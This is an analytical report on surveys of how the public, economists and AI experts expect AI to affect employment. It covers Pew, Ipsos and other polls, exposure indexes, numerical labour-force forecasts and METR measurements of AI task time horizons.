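| Occupation | Fewer jobs: public | Fewer jobs: experts | More jobs: public | More jobs: experts | Not sure: public | Not sure: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 73% | 73% | 2% | 3% | 13% | 2% |
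| Factory workers | 67% | 60% | 4% | 9% | 13% | 5% |
| Journalists | 59% | 60% | 5% | 6% | 19% | 6% |
| Software engineers | 48% | 50% | 24% | 27% | 16% | 3% |
| Musicians | 45% | 35% | 5% | 9% | 20% | 6% |
| Teachers | 43% | 31% | 5% | 12% | 20% | 4% |
| Truck drivers | 33% | 62% | 5% | 6% | 21% | 5% |
| Mental health therapists | 29% | 27% | 12% | 27% | 26% | 6% |
| Medical doctors | 28% | 18% | 7% | 13% | 21% | 5% |
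| Lawyers | 23% | 38% | 10% | 13% | 23% | 6% |
| All US jobs | 64% | 39% | 5% | 19% | 16% | 10% |

Pew asked each person about only five of the ten occupations, so roughly 2,700 adults and 500 experts rated each one. With samples that small, a gap of less than about five points between the groups could easily be due to chance. The largest gaps are for truck drivers (29 points) and lawyers (15 points). Both groups rank the other eight occupations in the same order, from cashiers down to doctors, except that the experts put journalists level with factory workers.

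The experts were much less pessimistic than the public about jobs in general, but not about these ten occupations. On average across the ten, 45% of each group expected fewer jobs. The ten don't represent the whole economy, so the experts may expect AI to create work in other occupations, though one told Pew's interviewers that AI was creating perhaps 10 jobs while taking away 1,000.

Unusually few members of the public (11%) thought AI would make little difference to the number of software engineers, compared with 45% for lawyers. People may agree that AI can write code but disagree about how much more software customers would buy if it were cheaper. Half of the experts expected fewer software engineering jobs, even though many of them presumably write code themselves.

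On average, about 20% of adults were unsure about an occupation, compared with 5% of experts. Leaving out unsure respondents changes the gaps between the two groups. About 30% of the remaining public and 40% of the remaining experts expected fewer lawyers, which narrows the gap from 15 points to about 10. For teachers, the same calculation widens the gap from 12 points to more than 20.

### What these percentages count

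Pew did not ask how large a change people expected. The 60% of experts who expect fewer jobs for journalists include everyone who expects any decline, so the figure is not a forecast that 60% of those jobs will go. Ranking professions by these percentages can also misrepresent which ones people expect to lose the largest share of their jobs. Suppose the 59% of adults who expect fewer jobs for journalists all expect a 5% decline, the 23% who expect fewer for lawyers all expect a 50% decline, and everyone else expects no change. The average expected loss would then be about 3% for journalists and 11.5% for lawyers.

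Pew's wording also doesn't specify what "fewer" is relative to. If a profession would grow by 10% without AI but grows by 4% with it, AI has led to fewer jobs than there would have been, but still more than today. Employment growth in a profession therefore would not prove respondents who expect fewer jobs wrong. The question covers only the number of jobs, so someone who expects just as many lawyers to work for lower pay would have to answer that AI will not make much difference.

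### How the public's ranking compares with exposure scores

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) lists the AI exposure scores that Eloundou and colleagues produced for 923 occupations, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mental health counsellors score 0.26, elementary school teachers 0.30 and secondary school teachers 0.33. Among doctors, anaesthetists score 0.25 and orthopaedic surgeons 0.33. Lawyers, journalists and software developers score higher than the counsellors and schoolteachers.

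The public's expectations match these scores for journalists and software engineers, whose work is relatively exposed, and for therapists, whose work is less exposed. Lawyers are the clearest mismatch, since the public ranked them last of the ten.

Cashiers and truck drivers score only 0.24, and many factory jobs score below 0.1, yet cashiers and factory workers top the public's list of jobs likely to shrink. The public could still be right, because the scores cover only language models, while Pew asked about AI in general, which includes factory robots and self-driving trucks.

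Other indexes rank some of these professions differently. For *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023) linked types of AI to 52 human abilities, such as oral expression, and scored each occupation by the abilities it requires instead of its tasks. When they counted only language modelling, legal services was the most exposed industry. Lawyers were not in the top 20 occupations, but 14 kinds of college teacher were, and clinical, counselling and school psychologists ranked 20th. By this measure, university teaching and therapy look far more exposed than schoolteaching and counselling do in Eloundou and colleagues' scores.

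Brookings Institution researchers also put legal work among the most exposed fields, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Americans worry AI is coming for these jobs*. But lawyers score only 0.36 on the International Labour Organization's exposure index, against 0.47 for historians and 0.55 for economists, according to the European University Institute. Most of this evidence suggests that the public underestimates how much of a lawyer's work AI could affect, but by how much depends on the index.

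None of these scores predicts job losses, so a mismatch doesn't prove the public wrong about employment. Lund and colleagues also point out that Eloundou and colleagues scored each job by dividing it into separate tasks with results that someone can check. Much of what teachers are employed to do, such as keeping order among thirty children, doesn't fit that description well.

### Why people might think law is safe and teaching is not

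Pew didn't ask people to explain their answers, so the evidence for any explanation is indirect. Its other questions count against the idea that people expect job losses wherever they think AI already does the work well. Asked whether AI today would do certain tasks better than people whose job it is, 26% of the public said it would make a better medical diagnosis, 19% a better news story, and 14% a better song. Yet far fewer people expected job losses for doctors than for journalists or musicians.

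Experts and the public may disagree about truck drivers because they disagree about how well AI would drive. In Pew's survey, 51% of experts thought AI would be better than a professional at driving someone from one place to another, compared with 19% of the public. Pew did not ask about any teaching tasks, and the only legal task on its list was deciding who gets parole from prison.

Personal experience with chatbots can't explain most people's answers either, because only about a third of adults had used one by August 2024. According to McClain and colleagues, 72% had heard of chatbots, and 47% of those had used one. Many adults who hadn't used one may have heard about students using ChatGPT for homework, which could have made teaching seem vulnerable, but Pew's data don't show whether it did.

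Questions about whether AI will be good for particular parts of American life offer a better clue. For each field, the table compares the share of people who expect AI to have a positive effect with the share who expect fewer jobs in a related occupation.

| Field and occupation | AI good for the field: public | Fewer jobs: public | AI good for the field: experts | Fewer jobs: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
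| News; journalists | 10% | 59% | 18% | 60% |
| Criminal justice; lawyers | 18% | 23% | 32% | 38% |
| Arts and entertainment; musicians | 20% | 45% | 48% | 35% |
| School education; teachers | 24% | 43% | 61% | 31% |
| Medical care; doctors | 44% | 28% | 84% | 18% |

The more optimistic experts are about AI's effect on a field, the smaller the share who expect job losses in it. The public's answers follow the same pattern except for lawyers. Americans may expect fewer teachers partly because they think AI will be bad for schools, but expecting to lose teachers could also be why they think so. With only five pairs of answers, the pattern is suggestive at best. Criminal justice is also a poor match for lawyers, many of whom never handle a criminal case.

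This pattern doesn't explain why the public is confident about lawyers' jobs. Distrust of AI in legal decisions may not explain it either, because the experts were almost as sceptical as the public and were still more likely to expect fewer lawyers. Only 10% of the public thought AI would be better than people at deciding who gets parole from prison, and 49% thought it would be worse. Among the experts, 20% thought it would be better and 48% thought it would be worse.

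Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School studied this kind of resistance more directly by surveying 2,357 US adults about AI automation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. They covered 940 occupations and separated objections that fade as AI improves from objections of principle, which remain however good it gets, according to the abstract of *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). Allwork.Space (2026) reports that participants supported automating 30% of the jobs, or 58% if AI did the work better and more cheaply. They strongly resisted automating jobs that depend on trust, care or human meaning.

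These results show what people want, and someone can oppose replacing lawyers with AI while expecting it to happen. Resistance to automating care would also seem to apply to teachers at least as much as to lawyers, so it doesn't explain why the public rates the two so differently.

As an explanation, licensing has the same weakness. Courts generally let only licensed lawyers represent other people, and researchers told The Philadelphia Inquirer that regulated fields such as medicine and law have been cautious about adopting generative AI. But American public schools generally require teachers to be licensed too, and the researchers were describing how fast these fields adopt AI, not what Pew's respondents had in mind.

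The share of people who are unsure is similar for lawyers (23%) and teachers (20%), which suggests that unfamiliarity with legal work isn't the main reason expectations for the two professions differ. Familiarity could still matter, because nearly everyone has watched teachers work for years, while many people have never hired a lawyer. Even so, knowing a profession well doesn't guarantee a realistic view of it. Brüll and colleagues found that German tax advisers ranked four tax occupations in much the same order as experts did, but most underestimated how much of the work AI could automate.

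Molly Kinder of Brookings told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Americans still think about AI in terms of "yesterday's automation", which mainly affected manual work. This fits the public's answers about cashiers, factory workers and lawyers, but not the 59% who expected fewer journalists. It also doesn't fit how office workers see their own jobs. In *What is Work For?* (2026), 40% of white-collar workers were concerned about AI replacing them, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Kinder may still be right about how people see occupations other than their own, but none of these studies tested this.

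### The public's expectations in 2026

Pew asked the public about jobs in general again between 22 and 28 June 2026, surveying 3,488 adults from the same panel. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that 71% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%, and the share expecting little difference fell from 14% to 10%.

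| Age | Fewer jobs, 2024 | Fewer jobs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% |

The share of people expecting job losses rose most among the youngest adults, by 12 points. That rise is probably too large to be due to chance, although the three-point rise among people aged 50 to 64 could be. In 2024 the youngest adults were less likely than people aged 30 to 64 to expect job losses, but the two groups are now about equally likely to do so.

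General unease about AI doesn't explain the whole increase. The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life hardly changed, from 51% to 52%. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 56% to 47%, even though they were no less likely to expect job losses. Among adults under 30, both measures rose, and the share more concerned than excited went from 39% to 55%. Many of these younger adults are studying or looking for a first job, so they may pay more attention to news about hiring, but McClain and Park don't report respondents' reasons.

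The 2026 figures cover only the public's views on jobs in general. No comparable survey of experts has followed the one from 2024, so the 25-point gap between experts and the public may have narrowed or widened. Experts have had reason to reconsider. Frank and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks leading models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every three months since 2024.

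## Expectations for one's own job and for other people's, across countries

In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, but workers in many countries are much less worried about their own jobs. The polling company Ipsos asks about both in its AI Monitor, an annual survey that covered 32 countries in 2026. In New Zealand, 58% of people thought AI would make the job market worse, according to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026). Among workers there, 56% expected AI to change how they do their job in the next five years, but only 23% thought it was likely to replace their job entirely.

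These answers are about different things. A job market can get worse through lower pay or longer job searches even if the number of jobs stays the same. A job can count as changed if the only difference is a new tool for writing emails. Ipsos infers that New Zealanders expect AI to augment their work because 56% expect change and 23% expect replacement. But if everyone who expects replacement also expects change, only 33% expect change without replacement, while 44% expect neither or are unsure.

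New Zealanders seem less worried about replacement than workers elsewhere. In the 2023 Monitor, which covered 22,816 adults in 31 countries, an average of 57% of workers expected AI to change their job and 36% expected it to replace their job, according to an article in the trade publication FM Business Daily. Ipsos reports that attitudes to AI have not shifted much since.

The country samples are small, about 740 people each in 2023, and only people with jobs can answer the questions about their own work. Ipsos does most of its interviews online, and in several countries its samples are more urban and more educated than the population. These samples contain too many office workers and too few farm workers and street traders, so they may overstate the share of workers who expect AI to affect their job.

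### Where workers worry most

About two thirds of internet users surveyed in South Korea and India felt that AI might replace their jobs, compared with about half in China and the United States, according to the financial data company S&P Global (2026). "Might" is weaker than the "likely" used in Ipsos's Monitor, so S&P Global's figures should be higher even if people in both surveys hold the same views.

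India also stands out in *What is Work For?*, a survey of about 2,000 working-age adults in each of four countries in June and July 2026. When asked about the greatest threat to their careers over the next decade, 27% of Indian respondents named automation by AI. Danish workers were the least afraid that AI would replace them. But the Indian sample was unusual. It came from an online survey, 77% of its members had a degree, compared with 43% to 48% in the other three countries, and 84% did white-collar work. Some of the difference between India and Denmark is probably due to the Indian sample's larger share of graduates and office workers.

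Denmark combines easy hiring and firing with generous support for people who lose their jobs. This could explain why Danes fear AI less, although the support only eases the effects of losing a job and doesn't make job loss less likely.

People can be enthusiastic about AI and still feel insecure at work. *What is Work For?* reports that Indians who use AI at work see it as a greater threat to their own jobs, but a smaller threat to society, than other Indians do. Ipsos found in 2026 that the same people are often both excited and nervous about AI. It is therefore risky to infer job worries from general attitudes, such as those reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which found that Southeast Asian countries are the most optimistic about AI and that North America and Europe are more sceptical.

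### The same gap before ChatGPT

Americans thought their own jobs were safer from automation than other people's long before generative AI chatbots. In a 2015 Pew survey, 65% of Americans expected robots and computers to do much of the work then done by humans within 50 years, yet 80% of workers expected their own job to still exist in its current form by then. Few of those workers would still be working in 50 years, so their answers were more about the future of their occupation than their own.

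The gap persisted over a shorter horizon. Route Fifty (2017) describes a survey by the news site Quartz in which 91% of respondents saw no risk to their job from AI within five years. Their answers were almost unrelated to their familiarity with AI. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) reports surveys in the United States and Germany in which a majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, while a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. The paper's first version appeared in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT, so the gap can't be a reaction to generative AI alone.

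### Software engineers on their own prospects

Software engineers may judge their job prospects better than most people, because they know the work and many use AI for it every day. Giray, Demirörs and colleagues surveyed 204 people in software jobs between May and November 2025 for *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025). Of these, 62% disagreed that generative AI would replace their current role within five years, and 21% agreed. But 54% expected it to reduce the number of software engineering jobs over the same period.

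They were also confident about their skills, and 84% believed that they could learn to use generative AI effectively in their work. Being able to learn this doesn't guarantee that an employer will pay well for it, particularly if 84% of one's colleagues can learn it too. Just under half (48%) disagreed that generative AI would make most of their current skills obsolete within five years, and the rest either agreed or took no side. On pay, 31% expected a fall and 45% did not.

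The sample was small and far from random. Giray and colleagues invited people they knew by email and on LinkedIn, and reached others through those contacts. The respondents lived in 38 countries, with only 24 in the United States. Half had at least ten years of experience, 59 were project or team managers, and 19 were top executives. Giray and colleagues estimate that between 79.27% and 79.61% use generative AI, but they got that range by resampling the same answers many times. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of five or six points.

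The makeup of the group may explain why its members expect fewer jobs but feel safe themselves. If employers respond to AI by hiring fewer junior programmers, managers and experienced engineers can be right about both. Autor and Thompson similarly predict that AI will raise senior engineers' pay and lower junior engineers' pay. However, the survey closed in November 2025, and AI has become much better at programming since then, so the same people might be less confident today.

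### How most people can be right about both

It is consistent to expect job losses while feeling safe in one's own job. If every worker held both beliefs and 15% of jobs then disappeared, 85% of workers would have been right about both.

The result changes surprisingly little when some workers expect to lose their jobs. Take 100 workers who answer as New Zealanders did, so that 23 think AI will probably replace their job. For simplicity, count the other 77 as calling their job safe, although some were probably unsure. If 15 of the 100 then lose their jobs, the outcome depends on who they are:

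| Who loses the 15 jobs | Workers who felt safe and kept their job | Share of the 77 who were right |
|---|---|---|
| Only workers who expected it | 77 | 100% |
| Workers at random | about 65 | 85% |
| Only workers who felt safe | 62 | 81% |

Even if all 15 lost jobs belonged to people who felt safe, four out of five of the people who felt safe were right. The 23 who expected to be replaced were right less often. At least eight of them were wrong, because only 15 jobs disappeared. With losses of this size, New Zealand's workers as a group would be too pessimistic about their own jobs, even though most feel safe.

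If half of the jobs disappear, however, at least 27 of the 77 who felt safe lose theirs. The gap is therefore weak evidence of whether people are mistaken unless they also say how many jobs they expect to disappear.

If employers shrink their workforces by hiring less instead of dismissing people, all 100 workers could be right to call their jobs safe, while people looking for work would find fewer openings. Surveys that ask only workers about their current job miss them and anyone AI has already replaced. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026), based on a probability sample of 1,533 Americans, reports that unemployed workers were more likely than others to feel that AI was already harming their line of work. They may have seen effects that people with jobs haven't, or unemployment may have made them more pessimistic generally.

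### Whether people are too optimistic about themselves

Psychologists use the term "unrealistic optimism" for the belief that bad events are more likely to happen to other people than to oneself. To test for it, researchers must ask people to compare their own risk with an average person's. The average of all workers' chances of losing their job must equal the expected share of workers who will lose one, so if every worker puts their own chance at 5% and the average worker's at 15%, they can't all be right.

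A representative survey of Poles comes closer to this test than the Ipsos questions do. Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me* reports that respondents saw less risk from AI for themselves than for "a citizen", and less for a citizen than for "a person in the world".

Even so, most people could be right, because a majority can be safer than average. If eight workers each have a 5% chance of losing their job and two each have a 55% chance, the average is 15%, and the eight are right to think they are safer than average. But the other two should say their risk is higher than average. In Poland, how people compared their own risk with other people's hardly varied with age, education or professional status. This is hard to explain unless some people underestimate their own risk, though the results concern risk from AI in general, not only the risk of losing a job.

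People also seem slow to revise their view of their own risk. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 US adults forecasts in which "transformative AI" would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that people who saw earlier dates became slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but hardly changed their views about when job losses would happen. They may be stubbornly optimistic, or they may reasonably doubt the forecasts or believe that employers will take years to adopt the technology.

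In *What is Work For?*, British and American workers rated AI as worse for society than for themselves, but Danish and Indian workers did the opposite, which is hard to reconcile with a universal bias toward expecting AI to hurt mainly other people. The comparison is rough, because the score for personal threat includes the chance that AI will significantly change a person's job, which isn't necessarily bad, while the score for society includes AI's effect on national politics. British workers may be gloomier about British politics than about their own work.

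People can also be optimistic about the kind of effect AI will have on them. *Invulnerability bias in perceptions of artificial intelligence's future impact on employment* (Barrera Jimenez, Arroyo Barriguete and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes believing that AI will affect other people's jobs more from believing that it will affect one's own job more favourably. A worker can believe the second without the first. In the Ipsos poll of Americans, nearly half of workers with a college degree thought AI would help them and improve their job, compared with one in five of those with a high school education or less. Graduates' work is more exposed to AI, so many of them seem to expect a large effect that is good for them, though the poll can't show whether they are right.

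### What workers know about their own tasks

Workers may feel safe because they know things about their job that outsiders overlook, such as how much of a teacher's day goes into calming children down or how long it takes a programmer to find out what a client wants. If workers use this knowledge to judge their own risk, those whose jobs are more exposed to AI should be more worried.

Comparisons of broad groups support this. In the four-country survey, white-collar workers were more likely than manual and service workers to expect AI to replace them, which is consistent with exposure scores. This pattern seems to be new. In a Gallup survey of more than 3,000 Americans published in 2018, 28% of people without a bachelor's degree worried about AI taking their job, compared with 15% of those with one. The surveys differ in their questions and countries, but the change is consistent with workers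 noticing that newer systems can write reports and code.

Within these groups, workers' judgement looks poorer. Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023), in *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, asked 3,012 employed Germans in May and June 2022 how automatable their occupation was. They compared the answers with a government research institute's estimates of the share of each occupation's core tasks that computers or machines could do without human help. On average, workers underestimated how automatable their occupation was, and those in highly automatable occupations made the largest errors.

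Guesswork could produce part of this pattern. Someone with no idea might answer 50%, which is too low if the official figure is 80% and too high if it is 20%. The official figures also rely on expert judgement and may miss obstacles that workers know about. They predate ChatGPT, so they are limited evidence about generative AI. Still, the errors are a reason not to assume that people know best about their own jobs. The employers in Brüll and colleagues' study, who were German tax advisers, made the same mistake.

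Workers' views on automation may depend as much on their feelings about their employer as on their knowledge of the work. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) reports that how routine a person's tasks are is not the strongest predictor of their views on automation, even though economists have long considered routine jobs the most vulnerable. Workers who solve complex problems were more positive, which fits the idea that workers' views reflect knowledge of their tasks. But workers who were satisfied with their job or felt valued by their employer were also more positive. Trust in an employer is relevant because a good one might retrain people instead of dismissing them, but it isn't evidence of what AI can do.

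In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,362 public-sector workers in ten countries in March 2025. They found that 16% of AI users were concerned about job security, compared with 23% of non-users. Users may have learned what the tools can't do, or people who feared the tools may have avoided them. The respondents came from a website where people take surveys for money, and a third of them worked in education, so the figures may not apply to other office workers.

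In an experiment that avoids this problem of who chooses to use AI, Lergetporer and colleagues told a random group of the German workers how automatable their occupation was. This raised the workers' concern about their professional future slightly, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. In highly automatable occupations, workers' stated likelihood of taking further training rose by 4.6 percentage points from 37.6%, but it didn't change in less automatable ones. Underestimating automation therefore seems to explain some of why exposed workers don't prepare for it, but only a little of why they feel safe.

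## Numerical forecasts by the public, economists and AI company staff

Most polls about AI ask only whether there will be more or fewer jobs. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected numerical forecasts for the US economy in 2030 and 2050. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly from a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency. The paper usually combines the company employees and policy researchers into one group of "AI experts", so its main results don't show the company employees' forecasts separately.

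The survey took eight hours on average. Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour, but only 147 of the 4,866 they invited (about 3%) finished it, and 121 of those met the criteria for the final sample. The questions were about the United States, but only 35% of the economists were from North America. Only two came from the list of well-known economists. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers to correct for location and experience. The members of the public came from an online platform that recruits people for studies, so they are not a probability sample.

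### Three scenarios for 2030

Each person gave the probability that AI in 2030 would best match each of three scenarios:

| Scenario | Software | Other knowledge work | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | It writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | They unload dishwashers in some homes |
| Moderate | AI does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | They do the dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis drive anywhere people can |
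| Rapid | AI outperforms all freelance software engineers | It outperforms all paralegals, clerical workers and customer service agents | They can help in any home or factory |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely companies use it. AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

Karger and colleagues then asked for two kinds of forecast. An unconditional forecast is what a person expects after weighing up everything that might happen. A conditional forecast is what the person would expect if a particular scenario came true. The unconditional forecast should be close to the average of the conditional ones, weighted by the probability of each scenario. For example, the median economist expected the economy to grow by 2.0% a year up to 2030 in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Economists gave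 these scenarios average probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. The weighted average is about 2.5%, which is also the economists' unconditional forecast.

The main measure of work was the labour-force participation rate, the share of the adult population that is working or looking for work. It was 62.6% in January 2025. The table shows the average probability each group assigned to moderate or rapid progress and its median forecasts for participation.

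| Group | Moderate or rapid progress | 2030 | 2050 | 2030, if rapid | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 59% | 62.0% | 60.0% | 60.6% | 57.7% |
| Economists | 61% | 61.0% | 58.3% | 59.1% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 62% | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 62.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 54.6% |

The public and the economists had similar expectations about AI itself, though the public gave the rapid scenario a slightly higher probability (18% against 14%). But the public expected a smaller fall in participation, both unconditionally and if the rapid scenario occurred.

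Economists expected labor force participation to fall from 62% in February 2026 to 55% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of that fall to AI, based on a comparison with the economists' forecast of 59.2% if progress is slow. The gap between the two forecasts is 4.2 percentage points, which is 60% of the fall and equals about 11 million people at today's population. Karger and colleagues rounded these figures down to "roughly half" and 10 million jobs.

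The calculation assumes that AI hardly affects participation in the slow scenario, and that ageing and other trends explain the rest of the fall. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes projections for the US Congress, does not use such a scenario and projects a much smaller fall, to about 62.2% in 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. If that is the better baseline, AI would account for much more than half of the fall to 55%.

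### What the forecasts imply for office work

Economists expected business and analytical jobs to grow from 20.4% of the labour force in 2025 to 22% in 2050. Given their participation forecast, about 12.8 of every 100 adults would do such work, the same as today. In the rapid scenario, economists expected the share to stay at 20% to 21%, but because fewer adults would be in the labour force, only about 11 to 11.6 of every 100 would have these jobs. AI experts and superforecasters expected larger losses in that scenario, with shares of 18% and 16% respectively.

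Economists also ranked groups of occupations by how they expected employment to change between 2025 and 2030. They were most optimistic about care workers, personal service workers, health professionals and the military, and most pessimistic about clerks, machine operators and assemblers. Karger and colleagues found no relationship between these rankings and the AI exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues. The comparison is noisy because each economist saw only ten of the 43 groups, but it suggests that economists don't treat exposure as a forecast of job losses.

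### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about the economy

Economists who forecast different participation rates may disagree about how capable AI will become, or only about how a given level of capability would affect employment. Tom Cunningham, an economist now at the AI testing organisation METR, argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mostly about AI rather than economics.

Karger and colleagues tested this with a variance decomposition, which divides the spread of the forecasts into parts. For participation in 2050, disagreement about what would happen in the same scenario made up 40% of the economists' total variance, and disagreement about how likely the scenarios are made up only 0.2%. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. In the rapid scenario, for example, the economists' 80% range for participation in 2050 ran from 45.5% to 61%, so many of them thought a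 much larger fall than the median was possible.

This result probably understates disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios because they didn't ask for ranges for each one. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario a probability of between 17% and 60%, and the researchers counted much of this disagreement as disagreement about the economy. But for economic growth up to 2030, a rough calculation suggests that counting it as disagreement about AI instead would shift only about 2% of the variance, because economists expected similar growth in the slow and moderate scenarios. Disagreement within scenarios made up 16% of the variance, so the conclusion still holds.

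A harder problem is that "rapid" has no upper limit, so one economist may imagine AI that just passes the threshold and another AI that far exceeds it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that respondents' written explanations suggest they understood the scenarios similarly. Economists often pointed out in these explanations that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and political instability.

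### Why most people expect fewer jobs but only a small fall in participation

In June 2026, 71% of Americans told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs, but the median member of the public in Karger and colleagues' survey expected the labor force participation rate to fall by only 0.6 percentage points by 2030 and 2.6 points by 2050. In 2024, Pew found that the public was much more pessimistic than AI experts about jobs. However, the public was no more pessimistic than AI experts when asked to forecast the participation rate.

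One explanation is that the questions measure different things. People who lose their jobs and look for new ones are still in the labour force. Suppose 620 of every 1,000 adults are in the labour force and 4% of them are unemployed, so 595 have jobs. If unemployment rose to 14%, only 533 would have jobs, a fall of 10%, but participation would still be 62%. Population growth can also offset a fall in participation. With 5% more adults in 2050, a participation rate of 60% would mean a slightly larger labour force than today. A person could therefore expect AI to destroy many jobs and still forecast a small change in participation.

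This doesn't explain the economists' forecasts, because the economists also expected unemployment to stay near 5%. It also doesn't explain why the order of the public and AI experts reversed, unless the public is more likely than the experts to think that people who lose their jobs will keep looking for work.

Anchoring is another possibility. People guessing an unfamiliar number tend to stay close to any number they have just seen, and the survey prominently displayed past data for each measure. Karger and colleagues suggest this may have made forecasts too cautious. It could have affected the public most, since few people know the participation rate. When asked to assume rapid progress, the public lowered its forecast for 2050 by 2.3 points, compared with 3.3 for economists and 6.0 for AI experts. That is consistent with stronger anchoring among the public, but the public may instead believe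 that capable AI would have a smaller effect. Hiding the past data from a random half of respondents would help distinguish these explanations.

The simplest explanation is that many people each expect a small loss. If 71% of people think AI will reduce participation by two points and the rest expect no effect, the median forecast is a fall of two points. Experts could be less likely to expect a loss but expect a larger one when they do. This would explain both surveys without anyone having made a mistake. Even a small percentage represents many people, since 2.6% of today's adult population is about seven million.

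The samples may also explain some of the difference. Pew's public sample was random and its experts were mostly academics, unlike the people in Karger and colleagues' survey. The small-loss explanation seems the most convincing, and anchoring may also contribute, but confirming this would require asking the same people both kinds of question.

### What each group wants the government to do

The public and economists differed much more about policy than about the economy. Karger and colleagues described six policies and asked whether the United States should adopt them. Economists most favoured retraining workers from industries at high risk of automation, with up to $25,000 a year for two years. About 72% of economists supported this, and it was also popular with the public.

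The largest gap was over a job guarantee, which would offer a federally funded job paying at least $15 an hour to any adult who wanted one. Among the public, 57% supported it, compared with 14% of economists. The public was also more likely to support a universal basic income of $1,000 a month (48% against 37%).

Different expectations about jobs can't explain the gap over the job guarantee. The public expected a smaller fall in participation than economists did, and economists thought the guarantee would raise participation more than any other policy. They may have objected to its cost or doubted that the government could create useful jobs. Their opposition to basic income fits their forecasts better, since they expected it to lower participation by two percentage points.

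Karger and colleagues didn't ask people to assume any particular AI scenario when answering these questions, so some of the public's support for a job guarantee may have little to do with AI. But their support could also reflect worries about outcomes they consider unlikely, which a median forecast doesn't show.

### How AI has progressed since the survey

The scenarios' software benchmarks are roughly comparable to METR's "time horizons". A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the best models in early 2025 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes, and found that this figure had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019.

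Progress was fast even while the survey was running. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest measured horizon was about five hours in January 2026 and about 12 hours by early March, though the 95% confidence interval for the second figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

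A 50% horizon of 27 hours is more than three working days, so by this measure the best models have already passed the slow scenario's software benchmark, which was completing half of all one-day freelance jobs by 2030. The moderate scenario requires them to complete almost all five-day jobs, which take about 40 hours each. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the 50% horizon will pass 40 hours in about two months, but "almost all" is a much stricter standard than half. Even if the horizon at that standard is only a hundredth as long, or 16 minutes, it would reach 40 hours in a little over two years at the same doubling time, well before the end of 2030.

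The 27-hour figure is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, which is still more than a working day. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so models could move through that range easily. This casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on progress since 2025, when the best models were already past 30 minutes.

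A more serious objection is that METR's tasks differ from paid work. A computer can check the answers to many of them, while a freelance client may change the requirements or reject code that passes every test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. The November update included tasks that require more judgement, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

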